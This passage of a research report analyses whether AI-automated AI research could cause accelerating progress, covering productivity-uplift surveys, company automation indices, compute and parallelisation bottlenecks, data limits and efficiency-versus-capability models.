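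In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Like r in the previous section, the result depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, the threshold falls to about 13% a point. If it grows tenfold, the threshold is about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. So the finding that the loop is still too weak holds only if efficiency grows fairly slowly or the true uplift is below fourfold. There are good reasons to expect the uplift to be lower.

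### What a fourfold uplift means

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold estimate "very likely to be an overestimate".

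In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. An earlier METR study measured the effect on experienced open-source developers and found that AI reduced their productivity, but it used tools from early 2025, so it is a better guide to that period than to the present.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a fourfold productivity gain can mean very different things. It could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings. It could mean that AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is a smaller benefit because adding people doesn't always finish a project sooner. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though people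 would have chosen different tasks without it.

Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as making everyone work 1.55 times faster would have. If the speed-up were truly fourfold, Redwood's median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Even if staff worked four times faster, research would speed up by less, because it also needs experimental compute. Redwood Research models the pace of algorithmic research as the speed of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. If labour speeds up fourfold and compute stays fixed, algorithmic research runs about 2.15 times faster. In this estimate, roughly two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, so overall progress runs about 1.75 times faster. The exponents are uncertain.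 Redwood Research considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their own calculation, since labour is only one input to research. The table below applies their method to several possible gains in research effort over the same 16 ECI points. The survey figures measure what people think AI does for their own work, so the survey rows probably overstate the gain in research effort.

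| Gain over 16 ECI points | Source of the figure | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Low end of METR's survey | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | High end of METR's survey | 4% | 0.28 |
| 2.15-fold | Fourfold faster labour, converted by Redwood Research | 5% | 0.31 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's poll, taken at face value | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | Needed to reach the threshold | 15% | 1 |

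The gain per point is an average over more than a year, and the gain has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If research effort had doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, enough to cross the threshold. Under Amdahl's law, the gain per point would shrink if AI improved only at tasks it already does quickly, so the trend depends on whether new models take over new kinds of work.

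Spending offers another way to estimate p. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI researchers should reflect how much those researchers contribute at the margin. Cunningham and colleagues use older Epoch AI estimates to suggest that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the same quality. Multiplying that by the AI researchers' share of spending gives p. If the share were a tenth, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least about half.

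That share was close to zero until recently. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These sums are large enough to matter, but the share can't be calculated without OpenAI's total research budget.

### The companies' automation indices

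Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their own measurements of how much research work they give to AI. Most of these figures describe the amount or type of work that AI does, rather than how much faster research goes.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index draws on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it grades work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 (Chan and colleagues date this figure to March) and 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work by August, but that none of the measured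 work reached AL5.

Part of the jump from 1% to 26% in half a year may come from where the boundary lies. If much of the work was already just below AL4, a modest improvement could move all of it across at once. The index also doesn't show whether the AI-led tasks had been holding research up. By Amdahl's law, a company that completely automated a quarter of its work would run at most 1.33 times faster.

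OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's research. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but we can't tell from the figure where it ended up. The share also measures an input to research. If running AI models made up a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while the other inputs tripled, total research effort would grow faster than the calibration assumes. Unless efficiency also grew faster, the return to research would fall to about 0.76, and the threshold would rise to about 20% per point.

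In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a person does, and researchers often run several agents at once.

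OpenAI also reported that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' text. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but it is weak evidence by itself because an important decision can take very few words. Researchers also ran more experiments each, with a record number in August. OpenAI's computing supply had grown too, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

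### Whether faster work has meant faster progress

These figures support the view that AI is getting closer to automating its own development. AI does more of the work, needs less help and is getting better at decisions that used to need a researcher. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Naam takes the sceptical view that researchers' output has risen but the rate of AI progress has not. OpenAI itself says that overall progress will probably not keep up with its usage figures. Anthropic went further in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. It had set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the overall pace of progress, and it estimated that to reach that threshold, AI's uplift to researchers would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

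Redwood Research doubts that estimate. Ten times the reported uplift would be a 40-fold speed-up of labour, which would make overall progress more than five times faster in its model. A labour speed-up of about 5.3-fold is enough to double progress in that model, and Redwood Research estimates that the AI Futures Project's model requires around eightfold. If Anthropic's fourfold figure measured the speed of labour, the company would already have been close to its own threshold in April, so the poll probably measured something looser.

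Redwood Research also criticises the system card's argument about timing. The card argued that if AI had helped produce an unusually large jump in capability, the credit would belong to earlier models, so the jump would not show that Mythos Preview was dangerous. Redwood Research objects that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more. The delay between using AI in research and releasing the resulting models is also a problem for the sceptical reading. Models released in spring 2026 came from research done with 2025 tools, so the steep rise in agent use during 2026 would show up in capability only later.

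The November report that Salvaggio describes is the first sign that it may have. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's benchmark gains had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. In Redwood Research's model, such a rise requires labour to run about four times faster, which Redwood had thought very unlikely for Mythos Preview. Either AI's help grew quickly over the summer or benchmark scores exaggerate the progress. The report makes it harder to defend the claim that only output has risen, at least for Anthropic, but one estimate based on evidence that outsiders can't see is not enough to reject that claim.

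### What the companies could publish

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share:

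- the compute used to train models since 2024, including post-training, to show how fast efficiency is growing
- research staff, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, since total headcount includes many people who do neither job
- spending on experimental compute, by area of research and over time
- spending on compute that runs AI models for research
- total research spending, with a price index, because chips get cheaper while salaries do not
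- the results of autonomous AI systems on real problems in training language models, compared with those of people and mixed teams at the same cost
- interviews with staff about where AI is still weak
- the share of technical advances that AI produces

The spending figures would make the return to research much easier to estimate, but measuring how research effort responds to capability requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A company could give some teams a newer model and others an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the difference would be hard to detect, because the threshold effect is only 15%. If they were 4.5 points apart, the threshold effect would be a twofold difference in research effort, which a moderately sized trial could detect. The company would have to judge the teams' research, since counting their code would bring back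 the problem that makes the current figures hard to interpret.

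## Compute, data and waiting time as limits on speed

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to find out which of their ideas work. Researchers can rarely tell from the description of a new training method whether it will help, so they compare a model trained with the method to one trained without it. These experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, while the final training of its released models took 10%.

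Automation multiplies researchers without adding chips. More researchers might make up for scarce compute by generating better ideas, designing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models first. But if every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists often put σ into this formula for research effort:

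E = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is experimental compute, L is labour, and the coefficients of ½ give them equal weight. If σ is 1, the formula becomes E = √(X × L).

Suppose that X and L both start at 1, and automation then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(½ + ½ × 1/1,000), or about 2. Research effort rises to about 32 if σ is 1, and to about 266 if σ is 2. The table also gives results for other amounts of labour and a milder shortage of compute.

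| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 16 | None | None |

With ten times the labour, the results differ by little more than a factor of two, so a company can learn little from modest growth about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

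Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. With complements, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress must eventually fade if ideas get harder to find. With substitutes, the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, so with equal weights it would have to be above 2. None of the central estimates of r reported earlier is that high. Redwood Research's formula also has σ = 1 but gives labour a weight of 0.55, so r would have to be above about 1.8.

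The acceleration could be large even with a ceiling. If σ is 0.8, research effort could rise almost 16-fold before the shortage of compute stopped the increase.

### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how four AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A larger increase in compute per employee implies that compute replaces labour more easily.

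The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. The price of compute was based on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

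In the paper's baseline specification, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58. This means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

As the largest models grow, experiments that resemble them need more compute. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu's second specification divides research compute by training compute, which gives the number of "frontier experiments" a company can run. If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, the experiment input grows tenfold in the baseline specification but stays the same in the frontier one.

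This reverses the result. Compute became cheaper per unit, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use extra staff instead. The estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

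The frontier estimate has a serious weakness because it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so only changes in staff numbers determine σ. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments implies a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

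The baseline estimate is also uncertain. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, they got 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. In practice, a σ of 0.89 would be a mild limit, because with equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour would still raise research effort about 16-fold.

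Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the specifications. The baseline uses better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. Wages, staff, compute and model size also rose together in these years, which makes their effects hard to separate with 27 observations.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The specifications differ on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can predict what will happen at full scale from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-scale experiment would use. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to keep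 avoiding the limit.

Chan and colleagues think this is plausible. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance improves with size, to extrapolate from very small models. Further research could improve these predictions, reduce the compute that experiments need, or find algorithms that need no experiments. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. Better algorithms alone don't solve the problem under the frontier specification, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

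Companies probably have the evidence to settle this question. They could check how often the method that did best in small experiments was also the best at full scale, and whether this happens less often as the gap in scale grows. The randomised trials of labour and compute described earlier would also help, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest making them cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour.

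### Algorithms that only help at scale

Compute may also limit what a good algorithm can do after researchers have found it. For this point, Cunningham and colleagues draw on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues. That paper is also the source of the earlier figures for progress in the first stage of training, which were 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, as in the earlier calibration, these figures imply a return to research of about 0.83 at large scale and 0.37 at small scale. Both estimates leave out post-training, and the lower one may partly reflect how little effort companies put into small models.

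Forecasters usually assume that capability, C, depends only on effective compute, or C = A × T, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose both are 100, so that C is 10,000. If AI researchers raise A to 10,000 while compute stays fixed, min(A, T) is still 100 and C doesn't change. If the company then builds ten times as much compute, T becomes 1,000 and C rises to 1,000,000. The better algorithms had no effect until the company added compute, and then they multiplied the effect of the new hardware.

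This case would also mislead anyone who measured algorithmic progress the usual way, by dividing capability by compute. As long as A was larger than T, the result would be T, so measured efficiency would rise with every new data centre even if nobody invented anything.

Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the usual formula is wrong, but also offer a counter-argument. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

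Rapid progress on fixed hardware may be possible, but nobody has a good estimate of how much progress would come from searching for algorithms that don't rely on growing compute.

### Training time

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example, because they can last three months or more. On the accelerating path described at the start, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the fifth takes 1.5. By then, researchers would be finding better algorithms faster than the company could train models that used them.

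A new calculation adds delays to the earlier example, in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If every discovery improves the AI researchers immediately, as that example assumes, progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months, by which time efficiency has risen about 370-fold. If the company upgraded the AI researchers only every three months, efficiency would rise about 15-fold in the same period. If each new model also spent three months in training, and so did not benefit from discoveries made during that time, the rise would be about sixfold. The delay has such a large effect because ideas keep getting harder to find while the AI researchers stay the same.

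That calculation is close to a worst case, since some improvements don't need a new model. Software that runs an existing model with less compute lets a company run more AI researchers at once, and post-training can improve the same model several times. More efficient training also shortens training runs, although efficiency used to shorten a run can't also increase the model's effective compute. If efficiency rises 16-fold, a company could train a model with four times the effective compute in a quarter of the time, or 16 times the effective compute in the same time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

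Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of the feedback loop the "generation time". Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so capability goes to infinity even if each round adds the same small amount. But if every round takes at least three months, only a finite number fit before any given date, so capability is still finite at that date, however much each round adds.

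Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can fall to zero. AI can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while rounds got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential when they could shrink no further, and later level off.

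A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, which few people expect, but still allows a fast takeoff. If effective compute tripled with each three-month generation, it would rise 81-fold in a year. The size of the gain in each generation matters as much as the number of generations, and AI researchers could make many discoveries during one training run for use in the next. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on tasks with automatically checked answers.

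### Limits on working in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that any company can use only a limited number of researchers at once. A second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Extra researchers help only if the company can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

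The growth law uses λ to account for some duplication of work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell adds a limit that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems work side by side. Research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

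He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

AI research faces similar limits. Some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. AIs doing research also need to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They have some advantages over people here, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum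 mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The effect of full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he objects to estimates of its timing that leave out the ceiling, which researchers have barely studied.

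Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run and don't show whether the agents had trouble working in parallel or had used up the ideas they could find.

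Trammell proposes a test that could separate these explanations. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and record the group size at which extra agents stopped helping. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools. If extra agents now kept helping in much larger groups, the ceiling would be easy to raise.

### Data and automatically checked tasks

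A more efficient algorithm still needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations are also limited, because people may struggle to show an AI system how to do things they can't do themselves.

Developers have partly replaced both sources with tasks that a computer can check. A model attempts a mathematical proof or a piece of code many times, a program marks each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that worked. The supply of this data grows with compute rather than with the number of people writing on the internet. AI systems could also design new tasks, so the data might become more plentiful as AI improves.

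Cunningham and colleagues report two opposing views of past algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better data. Some of those gains, such as filtering out bad training text, may happen only once. Ho and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, in which case data need not limit them. The difference matters for a software intelligence explosion because AI researchers can develop better algorithms inside a data centre but can't obtain every kind of data there.

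AI research is well suited to automatic checking because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, checking a result may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Ord warns that performance may level off wherever no program can judge the result.

Even within AI research, automatically checked tasks remove much of the data limit for coding and optimisation, but much less of it for the decisions people still make. Checking whether code runs faster takes minutes, while checking whether someone chose the right research project may take a large experiment and several months. Training AI to have better research taste could therefore run into the same shortages of compute and time as the research itself.

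### The slower loop through revenue and hardware

The discussion so far has assumed fixed hardware. In the slower economic loops mentioned at the start, better AI pays for more chips, which a company can use to train larger models, run more AI researchers and do more experiments. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyse connected loops like these in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues build on their method.

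The method treats algorithms, data and each use of compute as stocks that can speed up each other's growth. The strengths of these feedback loops add up, and if the total is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help, even if no single loop is strong enough on its own. Cunningham and colleagues add the software loop to a loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data, and to another in which it pays for experiments and AI researchers. Progress could accelerate even with no improvement in algorithms, if the revenue from each increase in capability paid for enough new compute.

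In the previous section, the software loop came to 0.56 if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, or 0.31 after Redwood Research's conversion. With the same figures for the other links, and assuming compute is two-thirds of research spending, the other loops would bring the total to 1 if each extra ECI point raised a company's budget by about 4% in the first case and 6% in the second. This rough calculation leaves out data and assumes that money buys compute at a constant rate.

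Nobody has a good estimate of the percentage. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but it depends on marketing and adoption as well as capability, and investors fund most of the companies' spending. Investors can pay for hardware long before the revenue exists. This makes the loop look stronger while they are optimistic, but the loop could reverse if they lost confidence.

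Chan and colleagues report a related result from Davidson and his co-authors. If AI automated both software and hardware research quickly enough, the result could in principle be an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. These conditions indicate whether growth would accelerate, but not how long that would take. Because new hardware takes years to produce, this feedback loop between AI and research matters most for a takeoff that lasts several years, or for restarting one that has run out of compute.

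### If compute grows more slowly

Compute has grown so quickly that a return to ordinary growth would be a large change. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute can't grow faster than the stock of chips forever. Some of the past growth came from longer training runs, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that runs will stop getting longer by around 2027. Electricity, investment and eventually the size of the economy could slow growth further, as could a deliberate pause.

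Slower growth in compute would limit capability both by making training runs smaller and by allowing fewer experiments, which would slow the search for better algorithms. The table gives rough estimates of these effects, assuming that staff numbers keep tripling each year, compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, and r is 1. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how ECI scores respond to effective compute.

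| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 17 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 10 |
| Compute slows, and so does research | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 7 |
| Compute stops growing | None | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.4 |
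| Compute slows, AI research makes up for it | 1.5-fold | 9-fold | 13.5-fold | 17 |

Research would slow gradually, because efficiency growth takes time to adjust to slower growth in research effort. If the newest algorithms work well only at large scale, the middle rows are too optimistic.

In the last row, AI researchers would have to increase algorithmic efficiency ninefold a year instead of threefold to keep capability on its present path, so efficiency would double twice as often as it does now. An acceleration in AI research could therefore begin during a hardware slowdown without changing the trend in benchmark scores. It would appear only in measurements that separate algorithmic progress from compute growth.

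## From algorithmic efficiency to capability

An AI company can use better algorithms to run more copies of its current system or to train a better one. The growth law measures both in a single unit of research effort, but if one copy of a system can't work out why a large training run failed, a million copies may not be able to either.

### Cheaper systems and better systems

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI replaces that single unit with a range of research tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He assumes that the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, and that the tasks are complements, so neglecting some holds back the rest.

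These definitions differ from everyday usage. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable. Under these definitions, it has become more efficient, because it could already write code.

The table shows how the two kinds of improvement interact. Each cell gives research output relative to a company with no AI. The values were newly calculated from Tadepalli's formula, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5 instead of his 0.61 to keep the arithmetic simple.

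| AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 80% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 9.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as much | 25 | 926 |

If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient but learns no new tasks, output rises from 9.6 to about 25. The ceiling is (1/0.2)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 25 here, because people still have to do a fifth of the tasks. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling would be 5, but in this model a company can partly make up for scarce human work with extra AI work. If AI instead learns almost all of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, output rises only to 11, since the same compute has to cover more work. With both improvements, output rises to 926.

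### Why the smaller return decides

Tadepalli turns this into two returns, both built from the λ and β of the growth law:

r_E = λη/β  and  r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency return) and the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles r_C times (the capability return).

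A software intelligence explosion requires both r_E and r_C to be above 1, because the slower of the two processes limits how fast research output can grow in the long run. If r_E is 3 and r_C is 0.8, AI labour becomes plentiful, but research is held back by the work that only humans can do. If the values are swapped, AI can do nearly everything, but there isn't enough AI labour to keep speeding research up. Research doesn't have to be fully automated, as long as the share of work that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

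To estimate r_E, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, by the logarithm of growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold, and gets 1.07. Estimating r_C is harder because nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories but has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and he uses the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much work the longer tasks contain. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from extra compute, he gets an r_C of 3.45.

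He then ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency return was the smaller one in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates that range from about 9% to 3.2-fold a year. Used alone, the lowest would give an r_E of about 0.1, but it leaves out algorithms that help only at large scale. The highest would give about 1.4, and he weights it most heavily because it measures the cost of running models. Adding experimental compute to the research inputs would lower his central estimate to 0.8. Because the result varies so much with the choice of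 data, it can't show that an explosion is likely, but it does show that better measurements of efficiency growth would help most.

The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, though the estimate of r_C relies on only the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same formula to every task longer than one hour, r_C would have been about 1.4. The model also leaves out shortages of experimental compute. It treats AI with better research taste than any person as merely more efficient, so it could miss an explosion driven by better choices of what to study.

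In the model, a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency, however fast capability rose. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by 6% would be enough. But estimates of efficiency growth differ too widely for any regulator to rely on that figure.

### When AI research skill runs ahead

In Tadepalli's model, capability means the ability to do AI research. In the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, this ability can improve faster and faster even if other abilities don't, because the self-improvement loop doesn't need them.

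Whether broad capability (the skills that most of the economy needs) also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to it. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, as on the accelerating path described at the start. If each doubling also adds only 70% as much broad capability as the one before, the broad capability gained per month falls by about 8% with each doubling, even though efficiency is accelerating.

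This could happen if scaling up today's methods were enough to beat people at optimising algorithms, but other skills needed data that nobody had. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also say a narrow acceleration could broaden if an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, because such an algorithm would help with almost everything.

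Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it becomes generally superhuman, which would give society more time to respond. This is only partly reassuring, because a system doesn't need broad skills to carry out damaging cyberattacks.

In takeoff forecasts, a narrow acceleration would make the Automated Coder arrive sooner, but not top-expert-dominating AI, which has to beat people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between these milestones could then grow even as AI research sped up.

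### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI will probably help with some parts more than others. The earlier example of a growth spurt had two training steps, only one of which AI could improve. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the overall efficiency of such a process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. The formula adds the compute each step uses. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A starts at 1. The table shows what happens as AI improves the second step.

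| Gain in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |

A hundredfold gain in one step less than doubles overall efficiency, and most of that increase comes from the first tenfold improvement. Progress then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other step. AI may do so, because a company has good reason to assign its AI researchers to whatever now uses most of the compute. A series of spurts could therefore look like steady acceleration if the gaps between them were short.

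Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI help, to distinguish a spurt from something longer. They expect larger gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run with less compute, than in work that takes more, such as designing new architectures. If nearly all the gains so far come from the first kind of work, estimates of r from this period will be too high for later periods.

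### How a measure changes the shape of a curve

Forecasters have to choose a scale for measuring capability before they can tell whether it is accelerating. In the made-up example below, each new model improves on the last by the same amount.

| Model | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 2nd | 105 | 2 hours | 12% |
| 3rd | 110 | 4 hours | 27% |
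| 4th | 115 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 5th | 120 | 16 hours | 73% |
| 6th | 125 | 32 hours | 88% |
| 7th | 130 | 64 hours | 95% |

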